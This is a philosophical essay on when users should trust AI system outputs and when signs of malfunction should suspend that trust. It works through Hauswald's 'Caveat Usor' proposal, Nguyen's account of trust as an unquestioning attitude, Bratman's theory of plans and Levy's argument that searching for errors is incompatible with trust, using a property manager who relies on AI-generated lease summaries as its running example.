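# Trusting AI without blind trust: when signs of malfunction should suspend trust, and why readiness to doubt differs from searching for errors

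## What it means to trust an AI system and to stay alert to its faults

On one philosophical account, trusting an AI system means accepting its outputs without asking each time whether they are right. Philosophers disagree about whether this attitude counts as trust, since a machine has no goodwill towards its users and makes them no promises. Blind trust, which continues despite any sign of failure, is risky, but a user who checks every output loses most of the time that the system saves. In 2023 the philosopher Rico Hauswald proposed a middle position, in which users may stop questioning the system as long as they stay ready to question it again when something looks wrong.

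Suppose a property manager asks an AI assistant to summarise forty leases, giving the rent, start and end dates, and notice period for each. The first few summaries match the leases. After that, the manager stops opening the leases and writes to tenants straight from the summaries. This usually works well. Then one summary gives a notice period of one month where the lease requires three, and the manager sends a letter with the wrong date.

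Perhaps the same summary put the end of the lease before its beginning, which should have made the manager stop and open the lease. In that case the manager overlooked a warning sign, meaning something that a user could notice and that makes an error more likely. Or perhaps nothing in the summary looked odd, and only comparing it with the lease would have caught the mistake.

### Reliance and trust

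The manager certainly relies on the assistant. Sanford Goldberg defines relying on something as acting on the supposition that it will do a certain thing, a definition the philosopher Jörg Löschke quotes in slides for the talk *Credible LLMs* (2025). Acting on a supposition does not require believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Trust*, following Richard Holton, explains that relying on an event only requires planning around it, so a person can do so while doubting that it will happen. A manager who suspects that the summaries are poor, but has no time for anything else, still relies on them.

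Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what else it requires. Annette Baier, whose 1986 work set the terms of the modern debate, looked at how people react when things go wrong. People may be disappointed when an alarm clock breaks, but a friend who breaks a promise betrays their trust. C. Thi Nguyen illustrates the contrast in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2023) with a teacher who notices that a colleague walks past the door every day at 11:55 and starts using this as the signal to leave for class. The teacher would have no complaint if the colleague failed to pass one day, but would have one if the colleague had promised to knock and didn't.

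Baier explained the difference by goodwill, since the teacher had counted on the colleague to care. Later philosophers have mostly dropped that explanation but kept the test of betrayal. Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting goodwill. Karen Jones holds that a trustworthy person treats being counted on as a reason to come through. Katherine Hawley holds that trusting people means believing they have made a commitment and relying on them to meet it. The test has exceptions. Parents sometimes lend the car to a teenager who they think may well misuse it, hoping that their trust will teach responsibility, and they can hardly claim betrayal if the teenager does misuse it. But the test separates trust from mere reliance in most ordinary cases. By any of these explanations, the property manager merely relies on the assistant unless the assistant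 has goodwill, responds to the manager's dependence or makes commitments.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Many philosophers conclude that only agents are proper objects of trust. Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, makes this more than a dispute over a definition by basing the argument on the function of trust, which is to help people overcome their vulnerability. Trust can do this only if the trusted party is able to respond to it. Al uses this point to answer three replies to the sceptic: that some people do experience trust in AI, that we already trust animals and institutions, and that trust between humans may be the wrong standard for a different kind of relationship. Al argues that animals and institutions could respond to trust, but narrow AI systems cannot. People should therefore direct their trust to those who can respond to it and whom they can hold responsible.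 For the property manager, that might mean the vendor, or the colleague who chose and tested the tool.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, also move the object of trust away from the machine. They argue that expertise requires a relation to understanding that AI systems lack, but that a person who uses a system well can form a hybrid with it, which can be an expert and a proper object of trust. Other philosophers worry more about opacity than about goodwill or understanding. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, discusses a dispute between Baron and Fan. Baron holds that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have a sound inductive basis, while Fan holds that opacity rules this out. Robertson finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows. The property manager's early comparisons with the leases are an inductive basis of this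 kind, though a limited one.

Nguyen accepts that some trust is a relation between agents, but argues that there is another form, which people can have towards objects. Trust in this sense is an unquestioning attitude, a standing disposition not to ask whether the thing will do its job. A climber who trusts a rope doesn't think about whether it will hold, and someone who trusts an online calendar follows it without checking it. A walker on firm ground can likewise think about other things. A walker in a muddy field full of gopher holes still relies on the ground but doesn't trust it, and so examines it before each step.

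Nguyen argues that even objects pass Baier's test. Climbers react to a bad rope with something much sharper than disappointment, and people speak of being betrayed by their own shaking hands or failing memory. Nguyen thinks this happens because we build such things into our own thinking and acting, so their failure feels like a failure of part of ourselves. Goldberg argues instead that anger at a broken phone is really anger at the company that made it. That explanation fits phones better than it fits the ground, which nobody designed. It also fits badly with a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope, who wants to know what that particular rope has been through, whatever its maker intended.

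How people talk is limited evidence, and Nguyen reports that philosophers who work on trust find the phrase "trusting the ground" bizarre. But Nguyen's claim does not make ropes open to moral criticism, and it leaves the accounts of trust between agents in place. Much of the disagreement with the sceptics is therefore about which attitude to call trust. A sceptic can grant that the property manager has stopped asking whether the summaries are right, call this unquestioning reliance, and still want to know when it should end. Löschke, in the announcement of *Credible LLMs*, proposes to assess language models for credibility instead of trustworthiness. Bell (2026), in the master's thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, goes further and objects to reworking concepts such as authority so that machines fit them. Bell would treat the AI as if it were a human source, while acknowledging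 that this is a model, and ask when relying on it is justified. The sceptics' case, if it succeeds, does settle where complaints should go, since the tenant with the wrong letter would have a grievance against people and not against the assistant.

### The proposal in *Caveat Usor*

Hauswald set out the middle position in *Caveat Usor*, a two-page abstract whose title means "let the user beware" and echoes the Roman legal principle that the buyer should beware. The programme of HLRS, the Stuttgart computing centre that hosted the conference, lists Hauswald as the speaker. PhilEvents' *SAS23* (2023) gives the conference dates as 30 November and 1 December 2023.

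The abstract describes two camps. "Trust enthusiasts" want developers to build trustworthy AI and hold that people can and should then trust it. Hauswald's example is the ethics guidelines that a European Commission expert group published in 2019. "Trust sceptics", among whom Hauswald counts Goldberg, regard talk of trusting a machine as a kind of category mistake and would speak only of reliance.

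Hauswald thinks each camp is partly right. Some forms of trust do require a trusted party with a strong normative status, or with feelings and motives, and current AI systems lack these. But trust is a cluster concept, covering several related attitudes, and people can have Nguyen's unquestioning attitude towards AI. A footnote adapts the definition to AI systems that serve as sources of information: to trust such a system in a domain is to have an attitude of not questioning what it delivers about that domain. Because trust can be limited to a domain, the property manager can trust the assistant on rents and dates and still question its reading of an unusual repair clause.

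Hauswald agrees with the enthusiasts that trust serves important functions in how people gain knowledge from one another, and that developers should make AI systems as trustworthy as they can. Unlike them, Hauswald rejects blind trust in any system, however well designed. Hauswald argues that trusting is always risky and that we can always be wrong to judge a system trustworthy, so trust should come with enough epistemic vigilance. Dan Sperber and colleagues discussed this notion in a 2010 paper, and it broadly means sensitivity to reasons for doubting a source or its claims. Hauswald uses the term more narrowly, for a disposition to suspend the unquestioning attitude, perhaps only for a time, when certain signs of malfunction or unreliability appear.

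A disposition can exist without ever showing itself, just as a glass is fragile even if no one drops it. Two managers might work through the same forty lease summaries in the same way, without opening a lease, even though only one of them trusts blindly. They differ in what they would do if a summary gave a lease an end date before its start date. Nobody could tell them apart by watching them on a day without errors, and the managers themselves may be wrong about whether they trust blindly.

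Hauswald does not count an active search for signs of malfunction as vigilance, because such a search "would be incompatible with trust". Hauswald does not argue for this claim but cites Levy's *In trust we trust*, a paper about hoax submissions to journals and a faked identity on social media. Part of the claim follows from the definition, since trust in this sense consists in not asking whether a summary is right, and someone who combs through it for mistakes is asking that. It is less obvious that every routine check amounts to asking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more a person monitors someone, the less they trust them, though perhaps only past a certain threshold. On that view, a manager who routinely opens every tenth lease may trust the assistant a little less than one who opens none, and still trust it.

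Hauswald's later work focuses on the standing of the source rather than the user's attitude. A chapter in *A Companion to Applied Philosophy of AI* deals with expertise and epistemic authority. An epistemic authority is a source in a much better position to know than the person who consults it, and Hauswald argues in the 2025 article *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* for widening that notion so that AI systems can qualify. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, quotes the article's definition of deferring to a language model, which is to take its outputs as indicators of truth strong enough for the user to adopt the belief they suggest. Mizrahi objects that such models are "bullshit machines" and cannot take responsibility for their outputs. Hauswald's reply, listed in the journal feed of the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, has as its title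 the question of why there should not be reliable bullshit machines. If reliability is what counts, the user of an AI system is in much the same position as someone reading a gauge, and a warning sign is anything that suggests the output does not match the truth.

### What the user has to notice

The abstract speaks of "certain signs" and does not list them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, supplies a list that could fill the gap. Lange rejects the view that the verdict of a superior AI system should replace the user's own reasons, and argues that it should join them as a weighty reason among others. In practice the user defers by default and withholds or revisits that deference in four situations:

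- the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI source disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Any of these would give the property manager grounds to stop. A manager who remembers negotiating three months' notice with that tenant has an independent reason without looking for one. But someone has to compare summaries with leases to discover recurring errors, and consult a second source to find out whether it conflicts with the summary. Lange also wants users to assess reliability continuously and to keep deference an "active, reflective process", which requires more of them than Hauswald's disposition does.

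Some reasons for doubt come from outside the output. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) defends careful distrust by the people a system affects when the social context gives them good reason to believe that its use conflicts with their interests. A tenant might reasonably distrust the manager's letter if the landlord profits from short notice, even when every date in it looks plausible.

The definition also doesn't explain how someone who isn't looking for signs of malfunction would notice one. The manager reads the summary to find a date for the letter and may read both lease dates without comparing them. The manager would have to notice the conflict without starting the search that Hauswald rules out. Experiments are needed to test whether people notice conflicts this way while they are busy with something else.

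People have reason to question a human authority who is incoherent, makes logical errors or departs from the standards of the field. Lange argues that AI systems lack such clear markers of failure because they display no hesitation, no self-doubt and no reasoning that the user can follow. This is too general. Many chatbots now hedge and print some of their reasoning, and users can see that a summary with impossible dates is incoherent. But a hedge helps the user only if it accompanies wrong answers more often than right ones. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2024) surveys the strategies that people use to judge more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a novel challenge.

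Hauswald's argument against blind trust shows that a trusted system may fail, but not that the failure will come with a sign. If a wrong summary looks exactly like a right one, a manager who is ready to doubt the system has no reason to do so, and will send the same letter as a manager who trusts it blindly.

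## Philosophical analysis: when an unquestioning attitude should give way

Even when a wrong output carries a warning sign, the user has to decide how seriously to take it. Hauswald's proposal in *Caveat Usor* leaves open how strong a sign has to be, how much of the system the user should doubt, and when the doubt should end. A property manager who finds a lease summary with an end date before its start date could recheck that summary, recheck all forty, or stop using the assistant. Nguyen's account of the unquestioning attitude, and the theory of intention behind it, settle some of these questions.

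### Two definitions and two dispositions

Nguyen defines trust in two ways. In the first, to trust X to P, where P is something that X does, is to have "an attitude of not questioning that X will P". In the second, which Hauswald adapts to AI systems, to trust an informational source in a domain is to have an attitude of not questioning its deliverances in that domain. Nguyen deliberately uses "deliverances" broadly, to cover a friend's testimony, the time on a watch, what we see and the order of Google's search results, so it also covers a lease summary. The manager may also trust the assistant in the first sense, to do things such as filing each summary in the right folder.

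Both definitions rest on two dispositions. People who trust X to P are disposed to accept immediately that X will P and to deflect questions about that acceptance. Because of the first disposition, the manager who reads that a lease ends on 31 March puts that date in the letter. If the manager has a doubt, perhaps because this summary is shorter than the others, the second disposition leads them to dismiss it. Nguyen is confident that people have the unquestioning attitude, but much less confident about this analysis of it.

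Nguyen stresses that an unquestioning attitude keeps people from deliberating at all, rather than making them discount evidence while they deliberate. So once a sign of malfunction has led the manager to open the lease and compare dates, the manager should give any mismatch its usual weight as evidence and not explain it away because of earlier trust in the assistant.

### The model: intentions and resolutions

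Nguyen takes the structure from work on planning. Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* starts from the fact that people have little time to deliberate and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Someone who has decided to fly home on Sunday can arrange a lift from the airport, but the decision would be of little use if they reopened it every hour. The default is therefore to leave an intention alone. In Nguyen's example, a person's bank balance may affect where they choose to have dinner, but once they have chosen, only something like a fire at the restaurant or a bad case of stomach flu will make them reconsider.

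Bratman distinguishes kinds of new information by their effect on a plan. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert. If they learn that they can't get in, they have to reconsider, because nobody can rationally intend what they believe to be impossible. If they learn of another reason to go, they don't need to reconsider. Other news falls in between, such as learning that the tickets cost more than expected or that a string quartet is also playing that night. Bratman calls these "prima facie triggers" of reconsideration. Reconsidering is worthwhile only if it would change the decision and the gain would outweigh the time and disruption. People seldom work this out case by case but rely on habits, which Bratman counts as reasonable if their expected long-term effects are good enough.

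In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton discusses resolutions, which are intentions meant to withstand inclinations the person expects to have, such as wanting a cigarette. Ordinary plans don't have this purpose, and *The Normative Power of Resolutions* remarks that it would be silly to call an intention to make pizza rather than pasta a resolution. Nguyen, drawing on a later book by Holton, describes a resolution as two intentions, one to do something and one not to let that intention be deflected. The two dispositions in trust come from this description. For Holton, people use will-power by refusing to reconsider, but refusing isn't always admirable. Someone who resolves to go two days without water to see what it feels like, and carries on despite an enormous thirst, is merely stubborn.

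Nguyen claims only that trust and resolutions work in similar ways, and they differ in what they protect against. A resolution protects a decision against desires, and Holton allows that people who drop a resolution because they have come to think its premise false are not weak-willed. Trust protects acceptance against evidence, which is harder to defend because evidence against a source is what ought to change a user's mind. Bratman's plans are a closer model because they too resist new information, and the defence of that resistance is that reconsidering has drawbacks.

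*Resolution and Resolve* (2023) questions whether the second tier can work. Temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid that the reasons behind the higher-order intention will look weak. This objection applies less to trust, which ought to give way to some things. But a vivid sign of malfunction is not always a strong one. A news story about a chatbot's absurd blunder might shake the manager's trust in the lease summaries when a column of slightly wrong rents would not.

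### How trust survives an interruption

Questioning a source on one occasion need not end trust in it. Nguyen imagines trusting a friend about all film trivia and then finding good reason to think the friend has made a mistake about the casting of Ozu's *Late Spring*. It makes sense to question the friend about that narrow matter, but trust in the friend's knowledge of films survives because the general disposition to accept the friend's claims has hardly changed. That trust would be gone only if any sort of consideration could now prompt questions about any of those claims.

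People can also question a source in general while trusting the particular things it tells them. Esi, another of Nguyen's examples, is a researcher who studies the failings of memory and accepts that her own memory has them. She still trusts her memory, because she acts without question on what she remembers about breakfast or the time of a doctor's appointment. Similarly, the manager can agree with a notice that the assistant makes mistakes and go on copying dates from the summaries. Nguyen grants that general questions may lead to particular ones, and with an AI system they sometimes should. If the vendor publishes a test in which one summary in four had a wrong date, that general finding is a reason to doubt the date on the screen.

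Someone who doesn't trust a source need not distrust it. Nguyen follows Katherine Hawley in recognizing a neutral state, non-trust, between trust and distrust. Distrusting something means having an actively questioning attitude towards it. In non-trust, a person has no settled tendency either way and responds to considerations as they come up. Nguyen trusts pavements, distrusts icy ground and non-trusts the average hiking path, walking along it without much thought but without resisting questions when it gets bumpy. The table applies these states to the property manager and adds blind trust.

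| Attitude | Ordinary summary | Summary with a minor oddity | Summary with an impossible date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | Questions it | Questions it | Questions it |
| Non-trust | Accepts it | Questions it | Questions it |
| Trust | Accepts it | Accepts it | Questions it |
| Blind trust | Accepts it | Accepts it | Accepts it |

A manager who is "ready to doubt" could be in a state of trust or of non-trust, and only the manager's response to minor oddities shows which. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* sets a higher bar for distrust than Nguyen does. It follows Russell Hardin in treating distrust as a disposition based on a judgement that the other party is untrustworthy. A manager who stops to reread one summary has made no such judgement about the assistant.

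### Conditions for suspending trust

None of these authors lists the conditions under which a user should suspend trust. Nguyen explicitly states one, that the reason for doubt must be strong. Four more are inferred from remarks and examples the authors offer for other purposes.

The user first has to notice the sign, which the manager may fail to do while looking for a single date. Bratman allows for this step by including salience and problem detection among the mechanisms that determine whether people reconsider their plans.

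The sign must also overcome the disposition to deflect questions. Nguyen requires reasons "significantly stronger" than those that merely count against believing that X will P. An unusually short summary is a slight reason to doubt its accuracy, because something may be missing, but a trusting manager lets that pass. A summary in which the lease ends before it begins can't be right. Nguyen offers no measure of strength for cases in between, but Bratman's test for plans could serve as one. Under that test, the manager should check the summary when doing so would probably change the letter and the change would be worth the time. This usually means checking a doubtful notice period but not a misspelt street name.

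Nguyen ties trust to a function or domain, so a sign of malfunction should suspend trust only if it is relevant to the task in hand. People who trust a doctor about medicine don't necessarily trust the doctor to play jazz, so a wrong note at the piano is no reason to question a prescription. Nguyen observes that the domain usually doesn't need to be stated because the trusted party has an understood role. A general-purpose assistant has no such role, so a manager who sees it botch a translation has to work out whether the mistake is a reason to doubt it about leases.

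How far doubt should spread depends on what went wrong. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* considers a well-tested system that gives one dangerous, outlying piece of advice. Its users are right not to follow that advice, but would lose out if they disregarded the system altogether. Doubt should spread further in another of the article's cases, where a patient from an ethnic minority knows that the developers trained a diagnostic system only on data from other populations. The patient has reason to doubt its diagnoses before seeing a bad one. The principle in both cases, as in the one about the friend and the film, seems to be that the suspension of trust should cover every output that the likely cause of the fault would also affect.

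Finally, the suspension of trust should end on definite grounds, because otherwise doubt can last too long or fade too soon. Nguyen describes losing trust in other drivers after a head-on collision, although Nguyen's assessment of the average driver had not changed. Users might also start trusting a system again after a week without problems, even though nobody has fixed it. A single good result proves little, and *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* warns against trusting a dangerous system just because one of its recommendations matched the guidelines.

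A test chosen in advance is better, such as requiring the next twenty summaries to match their leases. Even that test is modest, because if each summary independently had a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong, the assistant would still pass about 36 per cent of the time. Updates can also make the result out of date. Nguyen points out that Google Search might change without its users knowing, and a vendor can change the model behind an assistant in the same way.

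### A wrong date, bad sums and invented sources

Suppose the manager's assistant goes wrong in three ways over several months. The first error is the impossible dates. The manager opens the lease, finds that the assistant has swapped the start and end dates, corrects them and carries on. The manager suspends trust in that one summary, and only until they have read the lease. The suspension should extend to other summaries only if the cause is likely to recur, for instance if the lease sets out its dates in an unusual order and five other leases came from the same solicitor.

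Later the manager asks for the total rent from each building and notices that one total is smaller than the largest single rent in that building. Two more totals turn out to be wrong. The cause probably has nothing to do with any particular lease, so the manager should stop accepting any figure that the assistant calculates, including the rent increases that look fine. The manager can still accept names and dates that the assistant copies from the leases. The suspension of trust could end when an updated version of the assistant correctly does a batch of sums with known answers. The manager could also move the sums to a spreadsheet for good, which would permanently remove arithmetic from the domain of trust.

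Then the manager asks for a note on the law of notice periods, and the assistant cites three tribunal decisions. The manager looks for one of them to attach to a letter and discovers that none of the three exists. It is hard to tell how far this fault extends. It may affect only answers the assistant gives without a document to work from, which would leave the lease summaries sound, or the assistant may also invent clauses in leases. The likely cause of the swapped dates was plain, so the manager could start with a narrow suspension and widen it if more errors turned up. Here it is safer for the manager to start by not accepting anything the assistant reports about documents the manager hasn't seen, and to narrow the suspension after comparing a batch of summaries with their leases.

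The invented decisions also cast doubt on work the manager has already finished. Nguyen warns that errors spread easily among things connected by trust, and the assistant's earlier notes may already have shaped letters and budgets. If the manager questions only new outputs, any errors in those documents will remain.

The manager may still use the assistant in the meantime. Nguyen quotes a trail-running manual that tells runners not to trust stiles, bridges and other wooden structures. Runners still have to cross them, and the manual advises them to slow down and find something to hold on to. A manager with a deadline can likewise work from the summaries while comparing each notice period with the lease.

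### When firm trust becomes blind

Trust differs from non-trust because it resists some evidence, and it becomes blind if it resists too much. Hauswald's proposal therefore requires users to ignore weak signs of malfunction and respond to strong ones. But sorting signs into weak and strong seems to be a way of questioning the output. To decide that a short summary is no cause for concern, the manager would apparently have to consider whether it is right.

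Bratman's appeal to habit keeps the account from contradicting itself. An experienced driver may ignore a rattle in the boot but react at once to a new noise from the engine, without deliberating about either until after pulling over. A user could sort signs of malfunction by habit in the same way. But good trust then depends on habits that people may not yet have with a new kind of system.

If habits determine when a user reconsiders, the user can be reasonable and still be wrong. Suppose the manager's habits work well on the whole, but the manager ignores a minor oddity that turns out to have been a sign of an error. On Bratman's theory, ignoring it was still reasonable. Bratman recognises that this view risks what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship". Smart made that charge against people who justify moral rules by their consequences but keep to a rule even when breaking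 it would clearly do more good. Bratman therefore holds that people must reconsider, whatever their habits, when it is obvious to them that doing so would change their decision and be worthwhile. Trust in an AI system becomes blind when it passes this limit, as when a manager sees the impossible date but sends the letter anyway because the summaries are usually right.

Bratman makes an exception for people with a special reason to distrust their own judgement. Users of AI systems will often have such a reason, because people tend to consult a system on matters it handles better than they do. A junior doctor who thinks a recommended dose is obviously wrong may be the one who is mistaken. If that possibility always excused the doctor from checking, the limit would achieve nothing in the cases where errors can do the most harm. But a doctor who doubts their own judgement has reason to ask a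 senior colleague before giving the dose. The problem doesn't arise for signs anyone can recognise, such as an impossible date.

Weak signs also add up. Suppose the manager puts the odds that the assistant has a fault affecting notice periods at 1 to 20, and each minor oddity is twice as likely if the fault exists as if it doesn't. One oddity raises the odds to 1 to 10. Five independent oddities multiply the original odds by 32, to 8 to 5, which makes a fault more likely than not. A manager who deflects each oddity as it comes up, without keeping count, will never reach this conclusion.

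This is a serious gap in the account, but Esi's case suggests how to fill it. If someone can question a source in general and still trust its particular outputs, the manager can note oddities during the week and consider on Friday whether the assistant is still good enough for the work. This may still be a search for errors, and so conflict with trust, depending on what counts as searching.

### A layered model without resistance

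Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019), in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, avoid the tension by leaving resistance to evidence out of their definition. *Caveat Usor* cites their approach as similar to Nguyen's. Their central notion is control, which means collecting or processing further information about whether the trusted party is reliable. They distinguish three forms of trust:

- In simple trust, a person is willing to rely on something to do a task and plans to do so without control.
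- In reflective trust, a person believes that the thing is trustworthy, meaning that it has properties that are objective reasons to rely on it without control.
- Paradigmatic trust combines the two.

Simple trust and reflective trust can each occur without the other. Ferrario and colleagues describe a data scientist who helped to build an AI system and has good grounds for trusting its predictions. The same person may go along with the company's assumption that the system will serve its business goals without knowing enough about the business to have a view, which is simple trust alone. Two colleagues from countries that have been at war have only reflective trust if each judges the other trustworthy from past work but can't overcome an instinctive suspicion.

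Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) say in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* that trust in this model differs from mere reliance in that it involves no monitoring. Suspending trust then means starting to monitor again, which is easier to observe than a change in someone's dispositions. Trust can also return in this model. Ferrario and colleagues hold that past control is compatible with paradigmatic trust if the control has stopped, so a manager who tests twenty summaries and then puts the leases away can trust the assistant again. Simple trust excludes only information that people gather or process intentionally, so a manager who happens to notice an impossible date hasn't yet stopped trusting.

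But the model can't represent the differences in the table. A manager who plans no checks has simple trust, whether the first minor oddity would change that plan or nothing ever would. The model can't distinguish vigilant trust from blind trust until a sign appears, so Hauswald's proposal needs Nguyen's dispositions as well. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* blurs the line between trust and reliance. It ties the level of trust partly to the resources people put into monitoring and holds that all reliance involves some trust. By that measure, the runner on the wooden bridge still trusts it a little, and suspending trust means reducing it.

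The layered model is most useful when a user's beliefs change but their behaviour doesn't. After the invented tribunal decisions, the manager may conclude that the assistant is untrustworthy on legal points and still paste its next note into a letter, because the letter has to go out within the hour. The manager meets every condition for suspending trust except having time to act. Ferrario and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a company uses a cheap, inaccurate system because it can afford nothing better. They accept that such a company can have good reason to rely on the system, but argue that it is often better to improve users' alternatives, even if that removes their reason to trust their current system.

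## Philosophical argument: whether searching for errors is compatible with trust

A manager who notes oddities during the week and reviews them on Friday comes close to searching for errors. If Hauswald is right that actively searching for signs of malfunction is incompatible with trust, the manager has to give up either the review or the trust. Hauswald takes this claim from work on trust between people, where many philosophers accept it. They support it with a mix of a conceptual claim, that someone who is searching for errors is thereby not trusting, and a psychological one, that people who start searching tend to see faults everywhere and so lose the trust they had.

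### The case for incompatibility

Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even if they were healthy beforehand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes someone who trusts a driver to go straight home after work but secretly follows the car to make sure. The trust seems to disappear along the way, even if the driver never takes a detour. Levy imagines asking a friend to look after your children and then installing security cameras. The friend could fairly complain that you don't trust them at all, so Levy regards "trust but verify" as an oxymoron. Levy also sees a paradox in trust, because it exposes people to serious harm, which makes precautions rational, but taking those precautions destroys the trust.

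It isn't obvious what in these examples conflicts with trust. The friend takes offence, but the driver can't, because the driver never finds out. Following the car in secret also doesn't make a detour less likely. It only shows whether the driver went straight home. This fits Nguyen's view that active investigation itself shows a lack of trust, whatever the result. On this view, people can question something, get good answers and decide to rely on it, but they trust it only once they have stopped asking. A manager who opens the lease before sending each letter therefore doesn't trust the summaries, even if all forty match.

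The argument is much less conclusive about occasional checks. The dispositions Nguyen describes come in degrees and survive interruptions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that negligible monitoring plausibly leaves trust intact, but that it is difficult to specify how much is too much. The argument also cannot show that searching is unwise, because it concerns only what trust means. If checking every letter is worth the time, the manager should do it and do without trust.

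### How small doubts grow

Levy's psychological claim, if true, would give people a reason not to search. One of the cases behind it dates from 2020, when a neuroscientist announced on Twitter that an anonymous anthropology professor had died of COVID-19. The neuroscientist soon admitted to having invented the professor. In retrospect, there had been signs in the professor's account. It used stock photos in posts about the professor's activities, its requests for donations gave the neuroscientist's payment details, and it sometimes replied to questions addressed to the neuroscientist. The geneticist Michael Eisen, who had believed in the professor, concluded that "we should have known".

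Levy disagrees. A professor without tenure who feared retaliation might well use stock photos and let a friend collect money, so the signs were arguably just as likely if the story was true. Evidence of trustworthiness is usually ambiguous like this, and people read it according to what they already suspect. To a suspicious person, friendliness looks manipulative and nervousness looks like lying. Each apparent sign then leads them to find more, because of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Levy concludes that people who try to become slightly less trusting tend to end up distrustful. They will also turn away more honest speakers than frauds, because most speakers are honest.

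The odds calculation for the lease assistant shows how this could happen. Five minor oddities made a fault more likely than not, but only because each was twice as likely with a fault as without one. If the oddities are equally likely either way, the odds should not change, no matter how many appear. A suspicious manager who still doubles the odds for each oddity will end up expecting a fault without any evidence for it.

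But Levy cites no experiment in which people set out to be a little more careful and ended up distrusting everyone, and one of Levy's own examples suggests that people can become more careful without doing so. Most academics have learned to ignore emails from unknown journals asking for articles, and they still trust established journals. Levy attributes this to feedback, which adjusts vigilance automatically, and expects deliberate adjustments to be much cruder. Reviewers who read about retracted papers every day to sharpen their instincts will probably start looking for fraud in whatever they review, but that doesn't show that they would come to distrust most authors.

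The argument also creates a problem for Hauswald, because if suspicion makes innocent details look like signs of fraud, trust can make real signs look innocent. Levy accepts that the invented professor will seem trustworthy to anyone in a trusting frame of mind, and holds that everything people learn by trusting outweighs the occasional hoax. Hauswald's user, however, is supposed to stay trusting and still recognise signs of malfunction. A manager who trusts the assistant may assume that an unusually short notice period is a special term the tenant negotiated.

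### Noticing without looking

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) raise a related objection in *Epistemic Vigilance* against philosophers and psychologists who hold that people trust by default and examine claims only when circumstances call for it. Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues had seemed to support default trust. Participants read statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and after each one saw a signal that it was true or false. When distracted during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true, as if they had accepted each statement first and examined it afterwards.

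Sperber and colleagues answer that the participants had no reason to make an effort, since nothing in their lives depended on what a Monishna is. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran similar experiments with statements that could matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and did not find automatic acceptance.

The main objection, which doesn't depend on these experiments, is that people who examine a claim only when circumstances give them a reason to still need some way of recognising those circumstances. Sperber and colleagues conclude that people must be vigilant from the start, and that vigilance is the opposite of blind trust but not of trust. They compare it to walking through a crowd, where we trust the people around us enough to walk among them without hesitation, yet keep track of where they are heading and watch for anyone absent-minded or aggressive. This monitoring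 is usually unconscious and doesn't spoil the walk, and it increases when the situation requires. Similarly, when someone speaks to us, one mental process may work out why the message matters, assuming it is true, while another assesses whether to believe it.

Hauswald's vigilance is a disposition, but that alone doesn't answer the objection. A fragile glass can break without detecting the floor, whereas a manager has to notice the impossible dates before any readiness to doubt can take effect. Some kind of monitoring therefore has to go on while the manager trusts.

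Levy answers that this monitoring is implicit. Conscious checking, which does erode trust, begins only after background processes have registered warning signs. Levy draws on *Against Gullibility* (Fricker 1994), which argues against the view that hearers may believe any speaker unless they happen to be aware of strong evidence against doing so. Fricker wants hearers to evaluate speakers continually, but requires only that, throughout the conversation, they would register and respond to signs of untrustworthiness if there were any. This typically happens without conscious effort. Afterwards the hearer may be able to report disliking the look of someone, but not which details caused the dislike.

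This answer may seem only to move the search to another part of the mind. Fricker argues that a duty to constantly look out for reasons to doubt a speaker is "not very different" from a duty to assess the speaker. For Fricker, hearers who monitor are always assessing, although on many everyday matters they may presume that the speaker is trustworthy unless they notice signs otherwise. If so, a manager who implicitly monitors the summaries is still assessing them, which a trusting person is not supposed to do.

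The reply answers the charge of contradiction, because Nguyen's unquestioning attitude concerns deliberation, meaning what a person considers and tries to settle. Someone asleep in a house with a smoke alarm isn't looking for fires, although the alarm tests the air all night. Similarly, a manager who automatically notices a clash between two dates hasn't been deliberating about whether the summary is right. The search for errors still happens, but outside deliberation, so it doesn't conflict with trust in this sense.

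The move means that users lose control of the search. A manager can decide to open a lease, but can't decide to have a mind that catches wrong notice periods in the background, and can't easily tell whether it does. This makes advice to "stay vigilant" hard to follow. If the manager responds by reading each summary more suspiciously, the monitoring becomes explicit and trust lapses. Feedback is also harder to get than in Levy's academic networks, since a manager may never learn which letters were wrong.

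### From people to machines

Levy wasn't writing about machines. Levy thinks that when a reliable car won't start, its owner feels disappointed but not betrayed, which shows that the owner only relied on it. Nguyen disagrees, according to a footnote. By Levy's test, people don't normally trust AI systems, so searching for errors can't destroy trust in them. Hauswald can apply the conceptual claim to AI only by combining it with Nguyen's definition. The claim then applies easily, since people can question a lease summary just as they can question a friend.

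Much of the harm that checking does between people doesn't arise with an AI system. The friend who discovers the cameras may be hurt and less willing to help next time. Levy points out that trustworthy people respond well to being trusted, so checking up on them may weaken one of their reasons for being reliable. The lease assistant takes no offence, and its summaries don't get worse because someone compares them with the leases. Levy also fears that greater suspicion would add to the injustice suffered by people who are already believed less because of prejudice, but an AI system can't suffer that injustice. For the manager, the main drawback of checking is the time and attention it takes.

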